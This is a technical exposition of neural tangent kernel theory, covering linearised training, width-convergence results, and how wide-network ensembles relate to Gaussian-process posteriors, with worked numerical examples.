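f(x) = √(2/N)·(a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_N·max(0, w_N·x))

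Each w is a vector of weights, and both layers train. The factor of 2 makes K(x,x) = 1 for inputs of length 1. Take two such inputs 60° apart, so that α = π/3 and x·x′ = 0.5. Then

K(x,x′) = (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/π = 0.609

Θ(x,x′) = 0.609 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.942

and Θ(x,x) = 1 + 1 = 2. The closed form for this network's NTK in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) gives the same two values of Θ.

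If a very wide network of this kind trains on x alone and its output at x rises by 1, its output at x′ rises by 0.942/2 = 0.471. If only the output weights train, its output at x′ rises by 0.609.

Repeating the recursion adds hidden layers:

| Hidden layers | K(x,x′) | Θ(x,x′) | Θ(x,x) | Θ(x,x′)/Θ(x,x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 2 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 1.351 | 3 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 4 | 0.434 |

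K(x,x) stays at 1, so K(x,x′) is also the correlation between a random network's outputs at x and x′. It rises towards 1 with depth, and the ratio in the last column falls towards 0.25. These limits are the same for any two inputs that point in different directions, so the kernel of an extremely deep network of this type hardly distinguishes one such pair from another.

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ are also rougher than those drawn with kernel K. With one hidden layer, moving the input by a small angle α changes the function by an amount proportional to α for K and to √α for Θ, as in Brownian motion. At 10°, the standard deviation of the change is 0.17 for K and 0.41 for Θ. Using this NTK as a prior therefore means assuming a jagged function, even though both kernels come from the same architecture.

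A finite network's kernel varies around these values, depending on its random initial weights. For the network with one hidden layer, the empirical NTK at a single input has a mean of exactly 2 and a standard deviation of √(12/N), which is 0.35 at width 100 and 0.035 at width 10,000.

### Training a linearised network

Under the squared loss, the training of a linearised network has an exact solution. Write Θ̂ for the empirical NTK at θ₀, Θ̂ without arguments for its matrix over the context inputs X, and η for the learning rate. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights follow

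dθ/dt = −η J(X)ᵀ(f(X) − y)

The Jacobian of a linearised network never changes, so multiplying by J(X) gives the motion of the outputs:

df(X)/dt = −η Θ̂ (f(X) − y)

This is a linear differential equation. If f₀ is the network's output before training, its solution is

f_t(X) − y = e^(−ηΘ̂t) (f₀(X) − y)

The matrix exponential multiplies each eigenvector of Θ̂ by e^(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Each pattern of errors along an eigenvector therefore dies away at its own constant rate. Integrating the equation for the weights and multiplying by J(x\*) gives the prediction at a query input:

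f_t(x\*) = f₀(x\*) + Θ̂(x\*,X) Θ̂⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ̂t)) (y − f₀(X))

No training run is necessary to compute it. The formula requires only the initial outputs and the kernel.

At infinite width, the kernel matrix for the two inputs 60° apart has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2.942, for errors that are equal at the two inputs, and 1.058, for errors that are equal and opposite. Suppose the labels are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0. When ηt = 1, the equal part of the error has shrunk to 5% of its initial size and the opposite part to 35%, so the outputs are 0.80 and 0.15. The second output started at its label, but training on the first input moved it away, and further training brings it back.

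Jacot and colleagues took these unequal rates as a reason to stop training early. In a batch of 512 images of handwritten digits, the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next 0.00108, so the network learns the first pattern, an almost constant function, about 42 times as fast as the second. Patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, and stopping early leaves them mostly unlearned. By time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, where η is the learning rate. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noise variance σ² keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²), so early stopping has a similar effect to assuming some observation noise.

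If training continues until the errors vanish, the prediction becomes

f₀(x\*) + Θ̂(x\*,X) Θ̂⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is the posterior mean of the linearised network from the previous section, with independent unit-variance weight changes and no observation noise. Wide networks start with random outputs that average zero, so the average prediction over many initialisations is Θ(x\*,X)Θ⁻¹y in the limit. The NTK-GP originated when Jacot and colleagues identified this average as the most probable function, given the training labels, under a Gaussian process prior with covariance Θ.

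The trained outputs are Gaussian across initialisations because each is a linear function of the Gaussian initial outputs plus a constant. However, their covariance is not in general the posterior covariance of any Gaussian process prior.

### The theorem for real networks

The solution above is for the linearised network. Jacot and colleagues connected it to the real network by proving that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training if the total size of the training errors over time remains bounded. This condition holds for the squared loss. They assumed an activation function with a bounded second derivative, and they again took the widths to infinity one layer at a time.

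Lee and colleagues proved a version with an error rate, in which all the hidden layers have the same width N and grow together. They assume the squared loss, a fixed training set of distinct inputs, and an analytic NTK matrix whose smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive. The learning rate has to stay below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Then, for any query input of length at most 1, with probability as close to 1 as one likes over the random initial weights,

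|f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;t)| ≤ C/√N at every training time t

where f_lin is the output of the linearised network after its own training, and C depends on the data, depth and initial variances but not on N. The change in the empirical NTK during training has a bound of the same order.

In the two-input example, the learning rate threshold is 2/(1.058 + 2.942) = 0.5. At that rate, each step multiplies the equal errors by 1 − 0.5 × 2.942 = −0.471 and the opposite errors by 1 − 0.5 × 1.058 = 0.471. The linearised network would still converge at any rate below 2/λ_max = 0.68, but the theorem doesn't cover rates above 0.5.

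The proof has to avoid circular reasoning, because the weights stay close to θ₀ if the errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly if the weights stay close to θ₀. Lee and colleagues do this by induction over the training steps. As long as the weights are within a certain ball around θ₀, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least λ_min/3, so the errors fall by a constant factor at each step. The size of a step is proportional to the errors, so the step sizes form a geometric series that adds up to less than the ball's radius, and the weights never leave the ball. Inside the ball the kernel changes by at most a constant over √N, so the equations for the real and linearised networks have nearly the same solution.

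One of the conditions on the width has the form N ≥ (18C₁³R₀/λ_min²)², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, R₀ is a bound on the initial errors and C₁ is another constant. Halving λ_min therefore raises the required width sixteenfold. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, moving the two inputs from 60° apart to 10° apart lowers λ_min from 1.058 to 0.085, which alone multiplies the width required by this condition by about 24,500. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real networks can be much narrower and still stay close to their linearisations. The dataset has to stay fixed while the width grows because new training inputs can only lower λ_min or leave it unchanged, and they also add to the initial errors.

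Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalue is positive for distinct inputs of length 1 when the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation function is not a polynomial. The smoothness assumptions are more of a problem because they exclude ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Jacot and colleagues remarked that these assumptions simplify the proofs but don't seem strictly necessary, and both papers used ReLU networks in their experiments.

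### The 2018 and 2019 experiments

Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of a network with three hidden layers for ten random initialisations at each of two widths. At width 10,000, it varied little between initialisations and stayed almost fixed over 200 training steps. At width 500, it varied more and also grew during training. This growth probably explains why narrower networks learned faster in their experiments, since a larger kernel has the same effect as a larger learning rate. When they trained networks on four points on a circle, the average and spread of the trained functions were close to those of the infinite-width limit even at width 50.

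Lee and colleagues tested the predicted distribution on larger problems. They trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192 and tanh activation, on 128 examples, and tracked the outputs at inputs that blended two training examples from different classes. The mean and variance across the networks matched the formulas throughout training. The exact Bayesian prediction for the infinitely wide network, which uses K in place of Θ, was similar to the networks' outputs but noticeably different.

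In another test they measured how far the weights and kernel moved in ReLU networks of various widths, again trained on 128 examples. Relative to their size, the input and output weights changed in proportion to 1/√N. The weights between hidden layers changed in proportion to 1/N, because the change was spread over N² of them. The kernel's change was closer to 1/N than to the 1/√N in the theorem. This may be because, as in the tanh network above, the second-order terms carry the random signs of the output weights and mostly cancel when the weights move along the gradient, whereas the bound has to allow for the worst possible direction.

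The empirical NTK at the start of training is a better predictor of how a particular network will train than the analytic NTK. In a network of width N, the empirical NTK changes by about 1/N during training, but it starts about 1/√N away from the analytic NTK. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 images of horses and planes, and calculations with the empirical kernel predicted its training more accurately than those with the analytic one.

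Their largest test used a wide residual network, an image classifier with connections that skip over layers, with 1,024 channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) in each layer. They trained the network and its linearisation separately on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using the squared loss and gradient descent with momentum on batches of eight images. The two models' outputs on randomly chosen images agreed closely, as did their loss and accuracy curves. This result goes well beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover convolutions or small random batches. However, all of their experiments used learning rates small enough for the continuous-time equations to hold well, so they didn't test the larger rates that people often prefer.

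The agreement was weaker for classification with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. Some outputs then grow without limit, and an early gap between the network and its linearisation becomes much larger later in training. This gap appeared later in wider networks.

Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 32 to 4,096 examples. The error between the network and its linearisation grew with the size of the dataset at a fixed width, and fell as the network became wider at a fixed dataset size. They concluded that a larger model can offset the error that more data adds. How wide a network needs to be therefore depends on the dataset, and a width that is ample for 128 examples may be inadequate for a hundred thousand. Researchers call training in which the Jacobian hardly changes the kernel regime, or lazy training, and they have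 disputed ever since whether practical networks are in it.

### How fast finite networks approach the limit

Lee and colleagues' theorem is about one network and its own linearisation. Later work has simplified the proof and relaxed its conditions. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues add a penalty of ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the squared loss to discourage the weights from moving. They prove that the network stays within a constant times (log N)ᶜ/√N of its linearisation throughout training, for some fixed power c. With a positive β, they no longer need a positive smallest eigenvalue, because the penalty makes training converge. The trained linearised network gives the posterior mean of the Gaussian process with observation noise σ² = β. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves the same rate, without the penalty, for losses other than the squared error, under conditions that include a strictly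 positive definite Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs.

A separate line of work measures how far the distribution of a finite network's outputs is from its Gaussian limit. For untrained, fully connected networks of fixed depth, Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, prove that the distance shrinks as 1/N and that no faster rate is possible in general. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the outputs are exactly Gaussian, and their covariance, the network's kernel, varies by about 1/√N from one network to the next. Because the covariance is nearly right on average, only the square of that variation affects the overall distribution, so the distance shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit bounds for networks whose initial weights are not Gaussian.

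The measured rate of convergence depends on the architecture. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) compared 5,000 random networks at each width N with the limiting Gaussian process. As the width grew, the distance fell as N^−0.92 for a fully connected network, N^−0.80 for a residual network and N^−0.58 for a recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every time step. A tenfold increase in width thus reduced the distance by a factor of about 8 for the fully connected network but only about 4 for the recurrent one. The exponents may fall short of the ideal −1 partly because sampling noise makes small distances look larger than they are.

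Training makes the analysis harder. In *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) bound the quadratic Wasserstein distance between trained networks with one hidden layer of width N and a Gaussian process. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square gap achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. It is at most of order √((log N)/N) after training. Before training, it is of order 1/N, which suggests to them that their bound could be tighter. In simulations, they trained 10,000 networks on a single point at each of a range of widths from 2 to 256, and the distance fell as the width grew.

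The bound proved by Mosig García and colleagues contains a term that grows with the eighth power of the training time. The term comes from rare initialisations in which the kernel is badly behaved and the network may leave the kernel regime. It still vanishes in the infinite-width limit if the training time grows no faster than a power of the width. They don't know whether the eighth power reflects real behaviour or only their method of proof. Their result excludes ReLU, although they expect it to hold there too. Extending it to deep networks would require a new proof of the step that compares the trained network with its linearisation.

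## Is a trained wide network a sample from a posterior? 2019 to 2026

People often measure a network's uncertainty by training a deep ensemble, which is several copies of the network started from different random weights, and checking how far the copies disagree. For very wide networks trained on the squared error, the ensemble's average prediction is the noise-free posterior mean of the NTK-GP (see the previous section). But Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that, in general, the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model, so the ensemble's spread is not generally a Bayesian error bar.

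### Two kernels in one formula

Let w = Θ(x\*,X)Θ⁻¹, the row of numbers that turns errors at the context inputs into a correction at x\*. A very wide network that starts as the function f₀ ends training with the output

f₀(x\*) + w(y − f₀(X))

The random part is f₀(x\*) − w f₀(X). The starting function comes from a Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel K, so the variance of the trained output across random starts is

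K(x\*,x\*) − 2wK(X,x\*) + wKwᵀ

where K without arguments is its matrix over the context inputs. The covariance between the outputs at two query inputs x and x′ follows in the same way:

K(x,x′) + Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹KΘ⁻¹Θ(X,x′) − Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹K(X,x′) − K(x,X)Θ⁻¹Θ(X,x′)

A posterior covariance contains only one kernel. If Θ equalled K, the four terms would reduce to K(x,x′) − K(x,X)K⁻¹K(X,x′), which is the conditioning rule. They don't because the random starting function has covariance K, while gradient descent corrects it using Θ. Gradient descent uses the weights w, whereas conditioning on the labels would use K(x\*,X)K⁻¹, which gives the best linear guess of f₀(x\*) from f₀(X) when f₀ has covariance K.

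The ReLU network with one hidden layer from the previous section gives concrete numbers. Take one noiseless training point x and a query x\* 60° away, both of length 1. Then K is 1 at each input and 0.609 between them, and Θ is 2 and 0.942, so w = 0.942/2 = 0.471. The variance of the trained networks at x\* is

1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 + 0.471² = 0.648

The posterior variance is 2 − 0.942²/2 = 1.556 for the NTK-GP and 1 − 0.609² = 0.629 for the Gaussian process with kernel K.

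| | Variance at x\* before training | Mean at x\* if the label is 1 | Variance at x\* after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 1 | 0.471 | 0.648 |
| NTK-GP posterior | 2 | 0.471 | 1.556 |
| NNGP posterior | 1 | 0.609 | 0.629 |

The trained networks have the mean of the NTK posterior and nearly the variance of the NNGP posterior. Their variance is higher than the NNGP posterior's by (0.609 − 0.471)² ≈ 0.019 because they weight the training data using the NTK instead of the NNGP kernel.

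No other fixed Gaussian process prior has a posterior that matches this trained network either. To give the right mean for every label and every pair of inputs, its kernel would have to be a multiple cΘ, and its posterior variance would then be c times that of the NTK-GP. At 60°, matching the network's variance requires c = 0.648/1.556 = 0.417. But K and Θ are both zero between x and the input opposite it, so training on x leaves the output there unchanged and its variance stays at 1. The kernel cΘ gives a variance of 2c there, which requires c = 0.5 instead. One can always build a prior that fits the result for one set of training inputs, but it would have to change whenever the inputs did.

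Lee and colleagues mention one possible exception. If the activation function is the identity and the network has no biases, Θ is a multiple of K, and the trained networks are draws from the NNGP posterior. Such networks can only compute linear functions of their input, so the exception has little practical use.

Two other training procedures do produce posterior samples, both from the NNGP posterior. The first trains only the last layer and leaves the earlier layers random. The kernel that governs training is then K, which matches the covariance of the starting function. The second adds random noise to every step of gradient descent, along with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) shows that, with tiny steps and long enough training, the weights follow the posterior of a Bayesian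 neural network, and that its predictions approach the NNGP's as the width grows. The noise eventually removes the influence of the starting weights, so the mismatch between K and Θ doesn't matter.

### Which kernel is the prior?

The literature does not always distinguish the two kernels. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) says that the outputs remain a Gaussian process under gradient descent, with the kernel changing to the NTK. That is a fair description of the mean, but the covariance involves both kernels. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the NTK-GP posterior the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network. This treats Θ as the prior covariance of the network's outputs, although the paper correctly gives the covariance at initialisation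 as K.

With the usual prior of independent Gaussian weights, the exact posterior is the one with kernel K. A random wide network is a draw from that prior, as *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) also makes clear, where K is called the "random feature kernel". Θ is the prior covariance of a different model, the linearised network with random weight changes and a starting function fixed in advance. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022) make the same distinction in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, where Θ becomes the prior covariance only after a change to the training procedure.

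The name "NTK-GP" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Lee and colleagues used it for the distribution of trained networks, which has the mixed covariance. Bobby He, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Yee Whye Teh objected that people associate Gaussian processes with probabilistic inference, and used it for the process with prior covariance Θ, as we do here.

### Bayesian deep ensembles

The change to training comes from He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They looked at where the starting function, f₀, gets its variance. A network's output is linear in its last-layer weights, so f₀(x) equals the last-layer part of the Jacobian times the initial last-layer weights. Those weights are independent Gaussians, which gives f₀ the covariance K. During training, changes to the last layer contribute K to the tangent kernel Θ, and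 changes to the earlier layers contribute the rest, Θ − K. But f₀ has no random term with covariance Θ − K to match the earlier layers' contribution.

The repair is to add one, as follows:

1. Draw the network's starting weights θ₀ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights from the same distribution and set its last layer to zero. Call the result θ′.
3. Define a fixed function δ(x) = J(x)θ′, using the Jacobian at θ₀.
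4. Train f(x;θ) + δ(x) on the data, changing θ but never δ.

In the ReLU example, each hidden neuron has input weights wᵢ and an output weight aᵢ. If vᵢ is a fresh random vector for each neuron, the added function is

δ(x) = √(2/N) × (sum over neurons of aᵢ(vᵢ·x), counting only neurons with wᵢ·x > 0)

It has variance 1 at each input and covariance 1/3 between inputs 60° apart. These are exactly the values of Θ − K, since 2 − 1 = 1 and 0.942 − 0.609 = 0.333.

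As the width goes to infinity, δ becomes independent of f₀, so f₀ + δ has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. Adding δ doesn't change the Jacobian, because δ has no trainable weights, so training still uses Θ. The initial covariance now matches the training kernel, so the trained output is a draw from the NTK-GP posterior. He and colleagues call several networks trained this way a Bayesian deep ensemble. Computing δ(x) takes a single Jacobian-vector product, which automatic differentiation software can do without storing the Jacobian, and they describe the extra computation as negligible.

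The trained network's output at x\* is now

[f₀(x\*) + w(y − f₀(X))] + [δ(x\*) − wδ(X)]

The first bracket is the output of an ordinary trained network. The second has mean zero and is independent of the first, so it leaves the average prediction unchanged and can only add variance. In the example it adds 1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.333 + 0.471² = 0.908, raising the variance from 0.648 to 1.556. He and colleagues prove that, for any architecture with these limits, the NTK-GP posterior has at least as much variance as a standard ensemble, which has at least as much as the NNGP posterior.

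Some of the increase comes from the scale of the kernel, since the NTK-GP starts with variance 2 and the ordinary network with 1. The gap also grows with depth. With three hidden layers, K(x,x) is still 1 but Θ(x,x) is 4, and the variances at 60° are 0.55 for trained networks and 3.24 for the NTK-GP posterior, a ratio of about 6 instead of 2.4. So the repaired ensemble is Bayesian with respect to a particular prior, but the derivation does not show that the scale of this prior suits the data. He and colleagues say it is impossible to know in general when the larger variance will help, because real models are always misspecified to some degree. They expect it to help when the test data differ from the training data.

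They also describe a variant that doesn't rely on infinite width. It trains the linearised network, J(x)θ, computing the Jacobian at one random set of weights and starting θ at another. This gives an exact posterior sample at any width, with the empirical NTK as the prior covariance, although each member of the ensemble has a slightly different kernel.

### How the repaired ensembles performed

He et al. first tested the theory on the curve y = x sin(x), with 20 training points in two clusters and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They compared the exact NTK-GP posterior with ensembles of networks that had two hidden layers of width 512 and an activation function for which both kernels have closed forms. All the ensembles had similar means, but only the repaired one also matched the posterior's variance. The NNGP posterior and the other ensembles were overconfident away from the data.

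The second test used records of 2008 flight delays in date order, with the first 700,000 flights for training and blocks of 100,000 for testing. The test blocks started immediately after the training data and then 2, 3, 4 and 5 million flights into the year. The repaired ensembles gave slightly worse probabilities than standard ones when the test flights were close in time to the training flights, and better ones as the gap grew. With the test blocks pooled and only predictions above a given confidence level kept, the repaired ensembles had lower errors at every level.

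For classification, they treated the class labels as numbers to predict by regression, then rescaled the outputs on held-out data to get probabilities. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and tested them on both MNIST and NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. With ten networks, the repaired ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. On the combined test set, their error among predictions with confidence above 0.6 was over 15% lower than that of every other ensemble. This comparison counts every prediction on a letter as an error, since the networks could only answer with a digit, so it favors the uncertainty about letters that the repair is meant to produce.

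The advantage largely disappeared on harder images. He and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 100 channels per layer on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, photographs of house numbers. The repaired ensembles were among the best on CIFAR-10, but on the combined data the methods did not clearly differ in how well their confidence separated good predictions from bad ones. The results also depended on a scaling factor for the labels, which have to be on the same scale as the kernel because δ can't adapt during training. The choice of factor could trade accuracy on familiar data against caution on unfamiliar data. The experiments are good evidence that wide ensembles can reproduce the NTK-GP posterior, but weaker evidence that this posterior is the right one to aim for.

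### Variance from the kernel itself

All of these formulas assume that every network in the ensemble has the same kernel, which is true only at infinite width. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the leading corrections at finite width N. Each network has its own empirical NTK, so each generalises slightly differently from the same labels, which adds variance proportional to 1/N.

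Part of the correction depends on the labels, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. In the one-point example, the weight w varies between networks with a variance of about 0.44/N, so a label y adds roughly 0.44y²/N to the variance at x\*. At width 100, a label of 1 adds 0.004, which is negligible beside 0.648, but a label of 10 adds 0.44. (Strictly speaking, the variance at finite width is infinite, because a few networks have a kernel matrix that is nearly impossible to invert. Kobayashi and colleagues use an approximation that ignores these rare cases.)

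The 1/N rate held in tests with ensembles of 100 linearised networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, both for networks with one hidden layer, where the rate had been proved, and for deeper ones. In a small two-dimensional problem, the variance from the random starting function tracked the distance to the training points, while the variance from the random kernel tracked the angle to them. Removing one of these two sources of variance improved detection of unfamiliar inputs for some problems.

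Real networks also depart from their linearisations during training, and the 1/√N bound from the previous section is too loose to rule out a departure larger than the correction. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the correction survives if the kernel changes by only 1/N during training, which experiments suggest it does.

### Noisy labels and a penalty on distance

The results so far assume noiseless labels, and real labels are rarely noiseless. Allowing for observation noise takes two changes to the training procedure. The first is a penalty on the distance the weights have moved from their starting point, so that the loss becomes

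½‖f(X;θ) − y‖² + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖²

With β = σ², minimising this loss maximises the posterior density of a linearised network's weights, so training ends at the posterior mean with observation noise σ². In the example with σ² = 0.5, the weight w falls from 0.471 to 0.942/2.5 = 0.377. If the label at x is 1, a network whose output there starts at zero ends at 0.8 instead of fitting the label exactly.

The second change is to add fresh random noise with variance σ² to the labels, separately for each network in the ensemble. The penalty alone gives the right mean but too little variance, because all the networks see the same labels and so fail to reflect the possibility that the labels are wrong. In the example, the repaired ensemble with the penalty alone has variance

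2 − 2 × 0.377 × 0.942 + 0.377² × 2 = 1.574

at x\*. Noisy labels add 0.377² × 0.5 = 0.071, which makes 1.645, the exact posterior variance 2 − 0.942²/2.5.

He and colleagues took this recipe from work on reinforcement learning by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, who called it "randomised priors" and proved that it gives exact posterior samples for linear models. An ordinary wide network trained this way still starts from K and trains with Θ, so the mismatch remains. Adding δ as before fixes this.

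| Variance at x\* | No noise | σ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | 0.629 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary networks, with noisy labels and the penalty if σ² > 0 | 0.648 | 0.754 |
| Repaired networks (NTK-GP posterior) | 1.556 | 1.645 |

These calculations assume that a wide network trained with the penalty still behaves like its linearisation. He and colleagues assumed this, as did several others who used the same penalty, but the proof by Lee and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it relies on the training errors shrinking to zero. With the penalty, the errors don't shrink to zero, and in the example an error of 0.2 at x remains however long training runs.

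Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues closed this gap by following the gradient of the whole loss instead of the errors. The rate at which the gradient shrinks depends on the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which has three parts:

- JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian over the training inputs, and which has no negative eigenvalues
- the errors multiplied by the network's own second derivatives, which shrink roughly as 1/√N
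- βI, from the penalty

In a wide enough network, the third part outweighs any negative eigenvalues in the second, so the gradient shrinks exponentially. The weights then move only a bounded distance, which keeps the network near its linearisation.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note that, even with this result, the covariance of an ordinary ensemble of trained networks cannot be interpreted as a posterior covariance.

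### Choosing the prior mean with a shifted network

An individual wide network also has an arbitrary prior mean. Its trained output is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose prior mean is f₀, the network's random initial function. Averaging many networks removes f₀, since it averages to zero, but requires training them all.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove it with one network, by training

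f(x;θ) − f(x;θ₀) + m(x)

where m is any function the user likes. At the start of training, the first two terms cancel and the output is exactly m(x). Neither of the added terms depends on the trainable weights, so the Jacobian is unchanged. In the infinite-width limit the trained output is

m(x\*) + Θ(x\*,X)(Θ + βI)⁻¹(y − m(X))

which is the posterior mean of an NTK-GP with prior mean m and noise variance β. In the noise-free example with m = 0 and a label of 1, every such network gives 0.471 at x\*, whatever its starting weights. Ordinary networks give 0.471 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

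Setting the last layer's weights to zero would be a simpler way to make the network start at zero, but Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues warn that this doesn't give the desired prior. The derivatives with respect to the earlier layers' parameters are proportional to the last layer's weights, so they would also be zero, and the starting kernel would be K instead of Θ.

The shifted network stores a copy of θ₀, which doubles the memory for the weights, and also evaluates the starting network on each input. Training does not need to differentiate through that copy, and the method uses fewer resources overall than a two-network ensemble.

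In their experiments, the trained network's predictions approached those of the NTK formula as the width increased, on a synthetic problem and on datasets about flights, taxi journeys and songs. They couldn't compute and invert the kernel matrix for larger widths, depths or datasets, and training the network took much less computation. They also tested whether a useful prior mean reduces the data needed. They trained a network on one sum of sine waves, used it as the prior mean m, and then learned a second target that had the same slow wave but different fast ones. This gave lower test error than a zero prior mean, especially with 20 or fewer training points. The two tasks were designed to share structure, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often a related task will help.

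The shifted network provides no error bars because its output no longer depends on the starting weights. An ensemble of such networks would have no spread in the wide limit, so the posterior variance has to be obtained another way.

### Estimating the variance with one network

Random network distillation, a method for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning, also provides uncertainty estimates with little compute. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, the target, at the training inputs. The copy tends to be poor at unfamiliar inputs, so the method uses the squared difference between the two networks' outputs to measure novelty.

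Zanger and colleagues analysed this method in the infinite-width limit. The difference between the networks starts with covariance 2K, because each network contributes K, and training corrects it using Θ. Its final variance is therefore twice that of a standard ensemble, or 1.296 in the example. One of their corollaries omits the factor of two, but a later theorem includes it. Since the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent, half the mean squared error of a distillation network with M outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of M + 1 networks.

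They then replaced the target with the function δ from Bayesian deep ensembles. This gives the initial difference covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ, so the final difference is a draw from the NTK-GP posterior shifted to have mean zero. Adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample, and a network with M outputs gives M samples. In a test with 10 training points in three dimensions, the gap between the distillation errors and the corresponding ensemble variances fell sharply as the networks became wider. It is unclear how well the result carries over to networks that learn features, or to reinforcement learning, where the data keep changing during training.

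A different approach is to train a network to predict the variance directly. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, start from the NTK-GP posterior variance,

Θ(x\*,x\*) − Θ(x\*,X)Θ⁻¹Θ(X,x\*)

The second term has the form of a trained network's prediction, with the kernel values Θ(X,x\*) in place of the labels. So one can compute it without inverting a matrix, by training a wide network whose initial output is zero. The training inputs are the usual ones, each input's label is its kernel value with x\*, and the trained network's prediction at x\* is the second term. In the example, the label at x is 0.942, the prediction at x\* is 0.471 × 0.942 = 0.444, and the variance is 2 − 0.444 = 1.556.

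This requires a separate network for every query. To avoid that, the method gives the network a second input c, which represents the query, and trains it on pairs (x, c) with labels Θ(x,c). At test time, both inputs are set to the query. The estimate is no longer exact, because the network has to generalise to queries it didn't see in training, and learning about one query can interfere with learning about another.

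The practical version makes a further approximation by computing the labels from only the last layer's derivatives, which in a wide network give K instead of Θ. If all layers of an otherwise ideal network were trained on these labels for a single query, its estimate in the example would be 1 − 0.471 × 0.609 = 0.713, which matches none of the three variances in the first table. The paper describes its target as the variance of a deep ensemble, but its appendix explains that, even without the approximations, this is true only for ensembles with the repair by He and colleagues.

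The method nevertheless worked well at detecting unfamiliar images. The experiments trained networks on one of four sets of small images (digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters) and tested whether they were more uncertain about images from the other sets, or about distorted versions of the same images. The score is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, averaged over all the combinations:

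| Method | Score | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Similarity Distillation, with distorted copies of the training images as extra queries | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Contextual Similarity Distillation | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Random network distillation | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 92.3% | 96.9% |
| Bayesian network with a Laplace approximation | 81.4% | 90.9% |

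Using unlabelled images from the unfamiliar sets as extra queries raised the score to 98.6%, though this requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar data will look like. In a 3D maze game with rewards only at the goal, the method was the only one tested that found the goal in all ten runs of all three versions.

A high detection score doesn't establish that the network has learned the ensemble's variance. The single network scored higher than the 15-network ensemble it is supposed to imitate, and a more faithful imitation might have scored closer to the ensemble. Detection also depends only on the ranking of the uncertainties, so multiplying every variance by ten would leave the scores unchanged. The most direct comparison is on a two-dimensional toy problem, where the predicted variances looked similar to the variance across 100 separately trained networks.

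## Linearising around trained weights, 2019 to 2026

The analytic NTK depends only on a network's architecture and the variances of its initial weights, so it is the same whatever task the network is trained on. A kernel computed from the Jacobian at trained weights also depends on the training data.

The two-weight network f = a·tanh(bx) shows how the prior depends on the weights around which the network is linearised. At (a, b) = (1, 1), a noise-free observation at x = 1 that exceeds the prior mean by 1 raises the prediction at x = 2 by 1.05, because the curve is flattening. If training on nearly straight data instead leads to (3, 0.2), the same observation raises the prediction at x = 2 by 1.78, because the prior now gives more weight to functions that keep rising, as the training data did.

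In 1992, MacKay computed error bars by linearising a network around its trained weights. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups linearised modern networks in this way and used the resulting Gaussian process to compute error bars, transfer to new tasks and choose hyperparameters.

### The Laplace approximation as a Gaussian process

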